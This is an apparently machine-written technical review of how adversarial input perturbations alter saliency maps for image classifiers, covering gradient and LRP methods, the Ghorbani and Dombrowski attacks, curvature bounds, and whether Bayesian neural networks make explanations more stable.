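# Stability of saliency explanations under adversarial perturbation, and whether Bayesian neural networks improve it

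## Saliency maps, adversarial inputs and Bayesian neural networks

A saliency explanation scores each input feature of a neural network by how much it contributed to one prediction. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and the scores form an image called a saliency map (also called a relevance map, attribution or heatmap). Engineers use these maps to check whether a classifier relies on sensible evidence. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, mentions a competition-winning model that recognised horses by a copyright tag on the photographs, a kind of fault that a saliency map can expose.

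Small changes to the input can alter these maps substantially. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took a photograph that a network correctly classified as a trailer truck and changed its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. The predicted class stayed the same, but the focus of the saliency map moved to a cloud above the truck under all three explanation methods they tried.

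The network in that example is deterministic, meaning that training left it with one fixed set of weights. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) instead has a probability distribution over its weights, and its prediction is an average over weights drawn from that distribution. *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti, 2021) claims that averaging saliency maps in the same way makes them considerably more stable. Whether that is true, and why, depends a good deal on the method used to compute the map.

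### Gradients, paths and relevance

Let $S(x)$ be the network's score for the predicted class on an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, before the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. The simplest saliency map is the input gradient,

$$R_i = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}(x),$$

which costs one backward pass through the network. It measures how fast the score would change if feature $i$ changed slightly. Many implementations, that of Ghorbani and colleagues among them, take absolute values and rescale them to sum to one.

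Sensitivity is not quite contribution. In a linear model $S = \sum_i w_i x_i$ the gradient for feature $i$ is $w_i$ whatever the input, so a feature with value zero scores the same as one that is strongly present. Samek and colleagues prefer $w_i x_i$ for this reason, and gradient times input carries the idea over to non-linear networks:

$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

Both maps fail where the score has flattened out. A feature may have pushed the score up onto a plateau, and on the plateau its gradient is close to zero. Integrated Gradients avoids this by accumulating the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ (a black image, for instance) to the actual input:

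$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\,dt.$$

These scores sum exactly to $S(x) - S(x')$, a property called completeness, but they depend on the baseline $x'$. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of $S = x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$. Each feature gets ½ from the baseline $(0,0)$, whereas the first gets 0 and the second gets 1 from the baseline $(1,0)$. Neither result is an error, since each decomposes the change in $S$ from a different baseline.

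Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), the method at the centre of the Bayesian claim, works backwards from the output score, splitting it among the neurons of the layer below and then splitting those shares again, down to the pixels. The total should stay the same at every layer. A positive share at a pixel counts as evidence for the class, and a negative share counts as evidence against it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defines LRP by these constraints rather than by one algorithm, which is why several propagation rules exist.

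Write $a_j$ for the activation of neuron $j$, $w_{jk}$ for its weight into neuron $k$ of the next layer, and $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$ for what $j$ feeds into $k$. The obvious rule hands the relevance $R_k$ back in proportion to $z_{jk}$, dividing by $\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}$. But positive and negative inputs can nearly cancel, and then the denominator is close to zero and the shares explode. The Epsilon rule adds a small stabiliser:

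$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}\right)}\,R_k.$$

*EVO-LRP* (2025) uses this form. Carbone and colleagues print the rule without the sign factor, and their version would push a negative denominator towards zero instead of away from it.

The Gamma rule gives extra weight to positive connections, with $w^+ = \max(0, w)$:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'}(w_{j'k} + \gamma w_{j'k}^+)}\,R_k.$$

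The Alpha-Beta rule splits the positive and negative parts of $z$ and treats them separately:

$$R_j = \sum_k \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}^+} - \beta\,\frac{z_{jk}^-}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}^-}\right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,\ \beta \ge 0.$$

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses these constraints. Some later work, such as *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), writes $\alpha + \beta = 1$, which amounts to flipping the sign of $\beta$. Carbone and colleagues set $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.1$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. Setting $\beta = 0$ discards all negative contributions.

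### The Epsilon rule by hand

An example network has two inputs, two hidden neurons, one output and no bias terms. The hidden neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. The first hidden neuron has weights 1 and −1 on the two inputs, and the second has weights 1 and 3. The network's output is the second hidden neuron's value plus twice the first's.

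For the input $x = (2, 1)$, the first hidden neuron has the value 2 − 1 = 1, the second has the value 2 + 3 = 5, and the output score is 2·1 + 5 = 7.

We now propagate relevance backwards with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The hidden neurons contributed 2 and 5 to the output, so the denominator is 7.1 and their relevances are 7·2/7.1 = 1.97 and 7·5/7.1 = 4.93. The first hidden neuron received 2 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$, so its denominator is 1.1 and it passes back 3.59 to $x_1$ and −1.79 to $x_2$. The second received 2 from $x_1$ and 3 from $x_2$, so its denominator is 5.1 and it passes back 1.93 and 2.90. The total relevance is 5.52 for $x_1$ and 1.11 for $x_2$.

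The two sum to 6.63 instead of 7 because the stabiliser absorbed the rest. About half of the loss occurs at the first hidden neuron, where the inputs partly cancel. The stabiliser is designed to damp such neurons. The other methods give the following scores for the same network.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 1 | 7 |
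| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| LRP, Epsilon rule, ε = 0.1 | 5.52 | 1.11 | 6.63 |
| LRP, Gamma rule, γ = 0.1 | 5.67 | 1.33 | 7 |
| LRP, Alpha-Beta rule, α = 1, β = 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the Epsilon scores approach 6 and 1, which are the gradient-times-input scores. Sarpong and Commey list this match as a general fact about ReLU networks without biases. In such networks, a result about gradients therefore applies almost directly to Epsilon-rule LRP. It may not hold for the Alpha-Beta rule, which here gives $x_2$ three sevenths of the credit instead of one seventh.

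### Prediction attacks and explanation attacks

An attacker who could change the image without limit would succeed easily, so studies set a perturbation budget. The usual budget limits the change to any single feature, so the attacker must choose a perturbation $\delta$ with $\max_i |\delta_i| \le r$. For the trailer truck, $r$ was 8, presumably on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255.

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) spends the entire budget in one step. With $L(x, w)$ the training loss of a network with weights $w$, which is high when the correct class gets a low probability, the attacked input is

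$$\tilde{x} = x + r\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x, w).$$

The attack moves every pixel by $r$ in whichever direction raises the loss. To first order, this raises the loss by $r \sum_i |\partial L / \partial x_i|$, the most that any perturbation of at most $r$ per pixel can achieve. Imperceptible changes can be enough because an image has thousands of pixels and each adds a little to the sum.

Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\eta$ and recomputes the gradient at each one:

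$$\tilde{x}_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big\{\tilde{x}_t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\tilde{x}_t, w)\big\},$$

where Proj clips each pixel back to within $r$ of its original value. Because it can follow a loss surface that bends, PGD is generally the stronger of the two.

FGSM and PGD are prediction attacks, which aim to change the predicted class. An explanation attack aims to change the saliency map as much as possible while keeping the predicted class the same. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes a prediction attack as pushing an image across a decision boundary, and an explanation attack as sliding it along the boundary on the same side. Explanation attacks can be quite precise. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues perturbed one image so that its map spelled out a sentence announcing the manipulation.

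Attacks on the prediction and attacks on the explanation differ more in aim than in effect. A successful prediction attack usually changes the saliency map too. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) describes how such attacks weaken the map for the true class and strengthen the map for the wrong one. This is unsurprising, since a new prediction ought to have a new explanation. Carbone and colleagues are more interested in prediction attacks that fail. In a deterministic network, these often change the map even though the predicted class stays the same and the attack wasn't aimed at the explanation.

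Adversarial training is a common defence against prediction attacks. The developer attacks the training inputs and trains the network on the attacked versions with their correct labels. This still produces a single deterministic network, so it is the natural alternative to compare with a Bayesian neural network.

### What a Bayesian network averages over

A Bayesian treatment starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over weights that expresses what is plausible before any data arrive. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ measures how well a network with weights $w$ fits the training data $D$. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior,

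$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\,p(w).$$

Many different settings of the weights may fit the training data about equally well, and the posterior spreads its probability over them instead of picking one. To predict the label $y$ of a new input, one averages over the posterior, in practice with $N$ sampled networks:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, w_i), \qquad w_i \sim p(w \mid D).$$

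Getting the samples is the hard part, because nobody can compute the posterior of a realistic network exactly. The samples have to come from an approximation, and approximations differ enormously in how much computation they need.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape of height $V(w) = -\log p(w \mid D)$, so that probable weights lie in the valleys. The algorithm gives the particle a random momentum $\rho$ with kinetic energy $T(\rho)$ and simulates its motion in small steps,

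$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{\partial T}{\partial \rho}, \qquad \frac{d\rho}{dt} = -\frac{\partial V}{\partial w},$$

then accepts the end point $(\rho', w')$ with probability $\min\{1, \exp(H(\rho, w) - H(\rho', w'))\}$, where $H = T + V$. A perfect simulation would conserve $H$ and every end point would pass; the test corrects for the error of taking finite steps. With infinitely many samples the result matches the posterior exactly. Each small step, however, needs a gradient that in principle runs over the whole training set, which is 60,000 images even for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. And the guarantee concerns infinitely long chains. Carbone and colleagues used 100 warm-up samples and at most 100 posterior samples, for an MNIST network with roughly 670,000 weights, so "asymptotically exact" should not reassure anyone too much.

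Variational inference (VI) replaces sampling by optimisation. One picks a simple family of distributions $q(w; \nu)$, typically Gaussians, and adjusts the parameters $\nu$ to bring $q$ as close as possible to the posterior. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Since that divergence contains the unknown posterior, one maximises an equivalent quantity, the evidence lower bound

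$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(w, D) - \log q(w; \nu)\big].$$

This is close to ordinary training. If $q$ is a separate Gaussian for each weight, each has a mean and a spread, which roughly doubles the number of parameters. Drawing samples afterwards takes almost no compute. But a Gaussian describes the posterior only around one solution and leaves out the others.

Monte Carlo dropout takes even less computation. Ordinary dropout switches off a random subset of neurons at each training step. The Monte Carlo version also does this at prediction time and treats each random subnetwork as if it were a posterior sample. It works on any network trained with dropout, without retraining, and each sample takes one forward pass. Carbone and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it isn't guaranteed to capture the full posterior. They also left out ImageNet, the large photograph collection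 the truck came from, because Bayesian inference on networks of that size required too much computation.

### The posterior-mean explanation

Every method in the table above depends on the weights. If the weights are random, so is the saliency map $R(x, w)$, and the natural summary is its average. The posterior-mean explanation is

$$\bar{R}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p(w \mid D)}\big[R(x, w)\big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(x, w_i).$$

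A posterior-mean explanation from 100 samples takes a hundred times as much computation as a single map. For the input gradient, averaging the maps gives the same result as taking the gradient of the average score. This does not hold in general for LRP, because its rules divide by quantities that depend on the weights. The posterior-mean LRP explanation is therefore an average of explanations rather than the explanation of one averaged network.

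Carbone and colleagues illustrate the effect on one MNIST digit, using an FGSM attack that fails on both a deterministic network and a BNN of the same architecture. They compare the 30 per cent most relevant pixels before and after the attack. The fraction shared is 0.46 for the deterministic network and 0.68 for the BNN, while two random selections from the whole image would share 0.30. They call the two Bayesian maps "essentially identical", which overstates the similarity because about a third of the top pixels changed. The difference between the networks is in the direction they predict, but the comparison covers only one image.

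### What a stable map is worth

A pathologist might use a classifier that marks tissue images as malignant, and decide where to take a biopsy based on the regions its saliency map highlights. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies LRP to networks of this kind. Ghorbani and colleagues ask what happens if a second image, which looks the same and is also classified as malignant, produces a map that highlights a different region. The diagnosis is fine in both cases, but at least one of the maps is useless as a guide to the tissue. Someone with an interest in the outcome could cause this on purpose, and a check that looks only at the predicted label would not catch it. Random pixel noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation also rearranged their maps, though less dramatically.

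A saliency map can be unstable and still be accurate. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the gradients at the original and perturbed inputs are both correct, and that they differ because the network behaves differently at the two points. On this view, the instability is a fault of the network, and a method that smooths the map without changing the network would hide it.

An explanation method can also be stable without being accurate. A method that returned the same map for every input would be perfectly stable. Sarpong and Commey report a less extreme case, a well-known test of guided backpropagation, which is a variant of the gradient map that drops negative signals during the backward pass. Replacing a network's trained weights with random ones left its maps looking much the same. The test changed the weights and not the input, but a map that barely depends on what the network has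 learned cannot explain the network's decision. The posterior-mean explanation depends on the weights by construction, so this objection does not apply to it. However, the average of a hundred maps that disagree may be stable and yet describe none of the hundred networks.

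## How an attacker changes the explanation and keeps the prediction

An explanation attack solves an optimisation problem. For an input $x$ with saliency map $R(x)$, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \Delta\big(R(x),\,R(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_i|\delta_i|\le r\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{class}(x+\delta)=\mathrm{class}(x),$$

where $\Delta$ measures the difference between two maps. Ghorbani and colleagues set the problem up this way. Since their maps always sum to one, an attack gains nothing by making all the scores larger or smaller together. The attacker needs full access to the network, because the search follows the gradient of $\Delta$ with respect to the pixels.

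### Pushing relevance away from where it was

The obvious choice for $\Delta$ is the number of pixels that drop out of the top $k$. That number changes in jumps, though, and a gradient method can't follow it. Ghorbani and colleagues use three smooth objectives instead, with $\tilde{x}$ for the perturbed image:

- The top-k attack minimises $\sum_{i\in B}R_i(\tilde{x})$, where $B$ holds the $k$ highest-scoring pixels of the original map.
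- The region attack maximises $\sum_{i\in A}R_i(\tilde{x})$ for a region $A$ that the attacker picks. With the cloud as $A$, it produced the trailer-truck result.
- The mass-centre attack maximises $\lVert C(\tilde{x})-C(x)\rVert_2$, where $C(x)=\sum_i R_i(x)\,p_i$ is the map's centre of mass and $p_i$ is the position of pixel $i$.

Each attack works like projected gradient descent (PGD) with a new objective. It takes 300 signed-gradient steps of size 0.5, clipped to the perturbation budget. The objective has no term for keeping the predicted class, so the algorithm selects from the 300 resulting images only those that the network still assigns to the original class, and returns the one whose saliency map changed most.

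The main experiment used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network. The explanation methods were the input gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that propagates differences from a reference input. As a baseline, Ghorbani and colleagues moved each pixel up or down by $r$ at random. At $r = 8$, less than 30 per cent of the 1,000 most relevant pixels, on average, were still in the top 1,000 after this noise, for all three methods. Two random selections of 1,000 pixels from an image of roughly 50,000 would share about 2 per cent, so an attack could still reduce the overlap further. The top-k and mass-centre attacks were far more effective than the noise and about equal to each other. The network's confidence in its prediction did not change significantly.

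Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack. The maps for CIFAR-10 were also more robust than those for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 images are much smaller, so this result fits the idea that an attacker benefits from having more pixels to change.

Overlap scores exaggerate how much a viewer would see the map change. Random noise displaced most of the top pixels but left the map's overall shape largely unchanged. The mass-centre attack did change the shape, and its maps looked the most altered, although its overlap scores were similar to those of the top-k attack.

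### Choosing the whole map in advance

Even the region attack controls only how much relevance falls inside a region. Dombrowski and colleagues wanted to dictate the score of every pixel. Their attacker starts from a target map $R^t$, which can be anything, and runs gradient descent on

$$\mathcal{L}(\tilde{x}) = \lVert R(\tilde{x})-R^t\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert g(\tilde{x})-g(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $g$ is the vector of all the network's outputs. One term pulls the map towards the target, the other holds the outputs where they were, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. After each step the attacker clips the pixels to valid values.

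This problem differs from the one at the start in both constraints. Ghorbani and colleagues require only that the top class stay the same, while here the attacker tries to preserve the probability of every class. But the loss sets no hard limit on the size of the perturbation. The search starts at the original image, and Dombrowski and colleagues checked afterwards that the result still looked like the original.

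### Getting past the ReLU

Gradient descent on this loss requires the derivative of the map. If the map is the input gradient, the attacker therefore needs the network's second derivative. The slope of a ReLU is either 0 or 1, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. Sarpong and Commey note that, as a result, a ReLU network's prediction is piecewise linear and its attribution is piecewise constant.

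The two-input example network shows why this protects nobody. Its score is

$$S = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+3x_2).$$

For positive inputs, the input gradient is $(3, 1)$ wherever $x_1 > x_2$ and $(1, 3)$ wherever $x_1 < x_2$. The score is 4.03 at both $(1.01, 1)$ and $(1, 1.01)$, but the two features swap relevance. Changing each feature by 0.01 therefore reverses the explanation without changing the output. Gradient descent would never find this step, because the input gradient is constant around $(1.01, 1)$ and so its derivative there is zero.

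Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU by a softplus, a smooth curve that approximates it:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big).$$

The slope of softplus rises gradually from 0 to 1, and its second derivative peaks at $\beta/4$ where the kink used to be. With $\beta = 100$, the example network's map at $(1.01, 1)$ becomes $(2.46, 1.54)$. This only approximates the true map, but it now changes with the input. Shrinking the gap between $x_1$ and $x_2$ by 0.001 lowers the first score by about 0.04, which shows the attacker which way to move the input.

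A large $\beta$ matches the ReLU network closely but gives a usable second derivative only very near the kinks, while a small $\beta$ spreads the signal over a wider area but distorts the map. Dombrowski and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 10 to 100 during most of their attacks, which gave slightly better results but wasn't essential. For DenseNet-121, a deeper network, they had to raise it from 30 to 300 because the softplus maps did not resemble the real ones at lower values.

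The attacker uses the softplus network only to search for the altered image, then computes that image's map on the original ReLU network. The reported successes are therefore against the real network. Ghorbani and colleagues use the same substitution and final test. An attacker who skipped the substitution would find that the input-gradient map did not change and might conclude that it was stable. This is a case of gradient masking, in which an attack fails because its gradients are uninformative rather than because the target is robust.

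LRP behaves differently. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that its rules do not explicitly depend on the second derivative of the ReLU, and raising $\beta$ gradually did not speed up their LRP attacks. In the example network, the step across the kink affects the four kinds of map very unequally:

| Method | $(x_1, x_2)$ scores at (1.01, 1) | $(x_1, x_2)$ scores at (1, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
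| Gradient times input | 3.03, 1 | 1, 3.03 |
| LRP, Epsilon rule, ε = 0.1 | 1.14, 2.68 | 0.95, 2.89 |
| LRP, Alpha-Beta rule, α = 1, β = 0 | 1.03, 3 | 1, 3.03 |

The Epsilon map changes a little and the Alpha-Beta map barely at all. This is weak evidence that the rules are safe from attack. Dombrowski and colleagues used the same Alpha-Beta rule, which they call $z^+$, for every layer except the input layer, and their attack still reproduced the target map on a network of realistic size.

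### Results on VGG-16 and other networks

Dombrowski and colleagues attacked six explanation methods on VGG-16, a standard convolutional classifier, using its published ImageNet weights. The methods were the input gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and Pattern Attribution, which multiplies the weights by learned patterns before propagating backwards. For each method, they ran the attack on 100 randomly selected images. In each run, they perturbed one test image until its saliency map matched a target, the map of another test image. In one pair, they gave a photograph of a dog the saliency map of a cat.

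The predicted class stayed the same in every run. The median change in the output vector, $\lVert g(\tilde{x})-g(x)\rVert$, was on the order of 0.001 for all six methods. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets on all three similarity measures that Dombrowski and colleagues used, and the perturbed images closely resembled the originals.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that tests of explanation stability largely omit differences in the model's outputs. If an attack shifts the probabilities, part of the change in the map may correctly reflect the changed prediction. This objection has some force against attacks that preserve only the label, but little against an attack that holds the whole output vector nearly constant.

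Tests on other networks and on CIFAR-10 were narrower. The input-gradient attack gave comparable results on three other convolutional networks (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121). On CIFAR-10, Dombrowski and colleagues tested only LRP and illustrated it with two images. They trace the vulnerability to the curvature of the network's output surface and use that curvature to bound how much the map can change.

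### Altering the weights instead

Another kind of attack changes the network instead of the image. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, reran one that adds a term to the training loss so that input gradients match a meaningless patch in the top left corner of every image. Classification accuracy was the same as with ordinary training. The attack targeted only input gradients, but it also made the maps from two other methods uninterpretable. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) describes training networks so that their maps highlight the edges of the image. Sarpong and Commey mention a more worrying use, a model that discriminates on real data but appears not to under LIME and SHAP, two methods that explain a model by querying it on altered inputs. These attacks require control over training, and they affect every input. Someone with that control could presumably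 corrupt each network in a Bayesian average too, so averaging is a candidate defence only against attacks on the input.

### Newer networks and methods

VGG-16 and SqueezeNet are old networks, and several of the explanation methods in these experiments have successors, but the problem persists. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) describes the explanations of vision-language models, which process images and text together, as vulnerable too.

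The most detailed recent comparison is *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* by Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026). They tested ten explanation methods on four convolutional networks and four transformers, using images of skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. Their top-k attack included an extra loss term to preserve the original class. It ran for 100 steps and could change each pixel by up to 2/255, a quarter of the limit in the trailer-truck example. They attacked 100 images per method rather than the full test set, citing the computation required. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) attributes the heavy computation to second-order gradients with respect to the input, which such tests often need.

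The table gives their skin lesion results for ResNet50, a ReLU network, and ViT, a transformer. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two maps in fine detail. The agreement score first blurs both maps slightly, so small displacements affect it less. Both measures equal 1 for identical maps.

| Method | Network | SSIM | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | ResNet50 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
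| Integrated Gradients | ResNet50 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Input gradient | ResNet50 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| DeepLIFT | ResNet50 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| FinerCAM | ResNet50 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet50 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM++ | ResNet50 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| SmoothGrad | ResNet50 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| LibraGrad | ViT | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| AttnLRP | ViT | 0.95 | 0.87 |

SmoothGrad, which averages the input gradient over noisy copies of the image, was the most robust method overall for convolutional networks. AttnLRP, which extends LRP to the attention layers of transformers, did best on transformers, though not uniformly. Its SSIM was 0.53 on chest X-rays with MedViT, a medical transformer. Integrated Gradients had done well against Ghorbani's attacks but did less well here. DeepLIFT had a better SSIM than Integrated Gradients on ResNet50 for all three datasets.

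These scores may overstate how stable the gradient-based methods are on ReLU networks. The attack algorithm that Repetto and colleagues print differentiates the map directly, without a softplus step. ResNet50, DenseNet121 and VGG16 all use ReLU, so the part of the attack aimed at an input-gradient map would have no gradient to follow. ConvNeXt, the remaining convolutional network, uses a smooth activation, and the input gradient's agreement score is lowest on it in all three datasets. For skin lesions the score is 0.49, against 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. Other differences between the architectures might explain the gap.

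Repetto and colleagues also tested ordinary image degradation. Reducing the contrast of the skin images barely affected ResNet50's accuracy, but it lowered the SSIM of the input gradient to 0.36, not far above the 0.29 under attack. On the same network, SmoothGrad's SSIM was 0.61 or 0.62 under the attack, lower contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise. This similarity across disturbances suggests that SmoothGrad's own random noise accounts for much of the lost similarity, in which case 0.62 understates its stability.

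Published findings conflict on how stable LRP is for convolutional networks. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review of explanations in medical imaging, found LRP and guided backpropagation the most vulnerable to noise, with maps changing by more than 40 per cent under minor perturbations. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* lists a combination of LRP rules as one of the two best methods under data augmentation, the routine image changes that developers use in training.

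Part of the conflict probably comes from treating LRP as one method. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a sensitivity score for several methods, presumably the largest change in the map under small perturbations, so lower is better. The input gradient scores 1.45 and the Epsilon rule 1.25. These scores are close, as expected, since Epsilon-rule LRP is nearly equivalent to gradient times input. A version of LRP that uses the Gamma rule in part of the network scores 0.63, below SmoothGrad's 0.74.

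## Why small input changes can move gradients so far

An explanation attack moves an image along a path on which the network's output hardly changes. How much the input-gradient map can change along that path depends on the curvature of the output, and Dombrowski and colleagues derived a bound from this relationship. Training probably leaves accurate classifiers so sharply curved because the training data occupy a very small part of input space, though the bound itself does not explain this.

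### The surface of constant output

All inputs with the same score $S(x)$ form a surface in input space, just as all places at the same altitude form a contour line on a hillside. The gradient $\nabla S$ is perpendicular to this surface. Rescaled to length one, it is the surface's unit normal,

$$n(x) = \frac{\nabla S(x)}{\lVert \nabla S(x)\rVert}.$$

Rescaling leaves the relative relevance of the pixels unchanged, so for practical purposes the unit normal is the saliency map.

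An attacker who wants to keep the score exactly constant has to stay on the surface. If the surface is flat, as it is for a linear classifier, the normal is the same everywhere and no attack can change the map. If the surface is a sphere of radius $\rho$, a step of length $s$ turns the normal by $s/\rho$ radians, where $1/\rho$ is the sphere's curvature.

Most surfaces bend by different amounts in different directions. At each point of a surface in $d$ dimensions, there are $d-1$ perpendicular directions such that a step in any one of them tilts the normal only along that direction. The rates of tilt are the principal curvatures. Up to sign, they are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives $\partial^2 S/\partial x_i \partial x_j$, restricted to directions along the surface and divided by the length of the gradient. For a colour photograph of 50,000 pixels, the surface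 has about 150,000 principal curvatures, and an attacker may need only one of them to be large.

For a network with softplus activations of sharpness $\beta$, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

$$\lVert n(p)-n(p_0)\rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0)\;\le\;\beta\, C\, d(p,p_0).$$

Here $p$ and $p_0$ are two inputs with the same score, $d(p,p_0)$ is the geodesic distance between them (the length of the shortest path along the surface), $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest principal curvature in the neighbourhood, and $C$ depends on the network's weights.

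The first inequality comes from adding up the tilt of the normal along the path. The second comes from differentiating the network twice. The second derivative of a softplus is at most $\beta/4$, so the Hessian is no larger than $\beta$ times a constant that depends on the weight norms of the layers. Dividing this bound by the gradient's length bounds every principal curvature. This step requires the gradient to be longer than a fixed minimum throughout the neighbourhood, and $C$ grows as that minimum shrinks.

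### A single kink

A function of two features shows the effect of $\beta$:

$$S(x) = x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(10\,x_2).$$

At $(1, -0.001)$ the ReLU outputs zero, the score is 1 and the gradient is $(1, 0)$. At $(1, 0.001)$ the score is 1.01 and the gradient is $(1, 10)$. The second feature goes from no relevance to ten times the relevance of the first, while the output changes by 0.01. An attacker could remove that difference by lowering $x_1$ to 0.99, which brings the score back to 1. Points with the same output form a line with a corner at $x_2 = 0$, where the normal turns by 84 degrees.

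A softplus rounds off the corner. The second component of the gradient becomes $10/(1+e^{-10\beta x_2})$, which gives these values:

| Activation | At $x_2 = -0.001$ | At $x_2 = +0.001$ | Change | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, β = 1 | 4.975 | 5.025 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 4.75 | 5.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | 2.69 | 7.31 | 4.62 | 5 |
| Softplus, β = 1000 | 0.0005 | 9.9995 | 10.00 | 50 |
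| ReLU | 0 | 10 | 10 | none |

The last column uses a simpler bound from *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020). Along any path, the gradient changes by at most the path's length times the largest Hessian norm. In this example the only nonzero second derivative is at most $100\beta/4 = 25\beta$, and the path has length 0.002, so the bound is $0.05\beta$. The bound is nearly exact for small $\beta$, but it is useless for large $\beta$ because the gradient cannot change by more than 10 units.

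The map at $\beta = 1$ is stable, but it explains a slightly different network, whose score at $(1, 0)$ is about 1.69 instead of 1. The map gives the second feature a relevance of about 5 on both sides of the kink, halfway between the two correct values.

### Limits of the curvature bound

The 2019 theorem requires the output to stay exactly constant, but real attacks only keep it nearly constant. The 2020 bound drops this condition and applies to the gradient without rescaling. It also doesn't require a minimum gradient length. This matters in flat regions, where the unit normal can change direction sharply even though every component of the gradient is tiny.

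ReLU networks need a separate bound, since both bounds become infinite as $\beta$ grows. The gradient of a ReLU network changes only when the path crosses a kink. For a path of constant output, Dombrowski and colleagues therefore bound the squared change in the gradient by the number of kinks crossed times the product of the squared weight norms of all layers. The two-feature example crosses one kink. Written as a two-layer network, it has squared weight norms of 101 and 2, so the gradient can change by at most $\sqrt{202} \approx 14.2$, and it actually changes by 10.

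For deep networks, the weight-based bounds are far too loose to predict anything. One of the CIFAR-10 networks in the 2020 experiments had six layers of weights, weight norms of about 30 and a measured Hessian norm of about 500. Using 30 for every layer in the formula gives a bound of about $10^{18}$. The bounds are still useful for showing the direction of the effect, since smaller weights and smoother activations lower them. Measured curvature does seem to matter. Among the networks in those experiments trained without weight decay, the one with a Hessian norm of 504 had less stable maps under noise than one with a norm of 59.

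An attack budget limits the change to each pixel, but these bounds use the total length of the step. Changing 150,000 colour values by 8 levels each gives a step of length $8\sqrt{150{,}000}$, or about 3,100. Switching about 150 of those values from zero to the maximum of 255 would move the input just as far. The path along the surface can be even longer if the surface is curved. A change that nobody can see may therefore move the input a long way, leaving plenty of room for the normal to turn.

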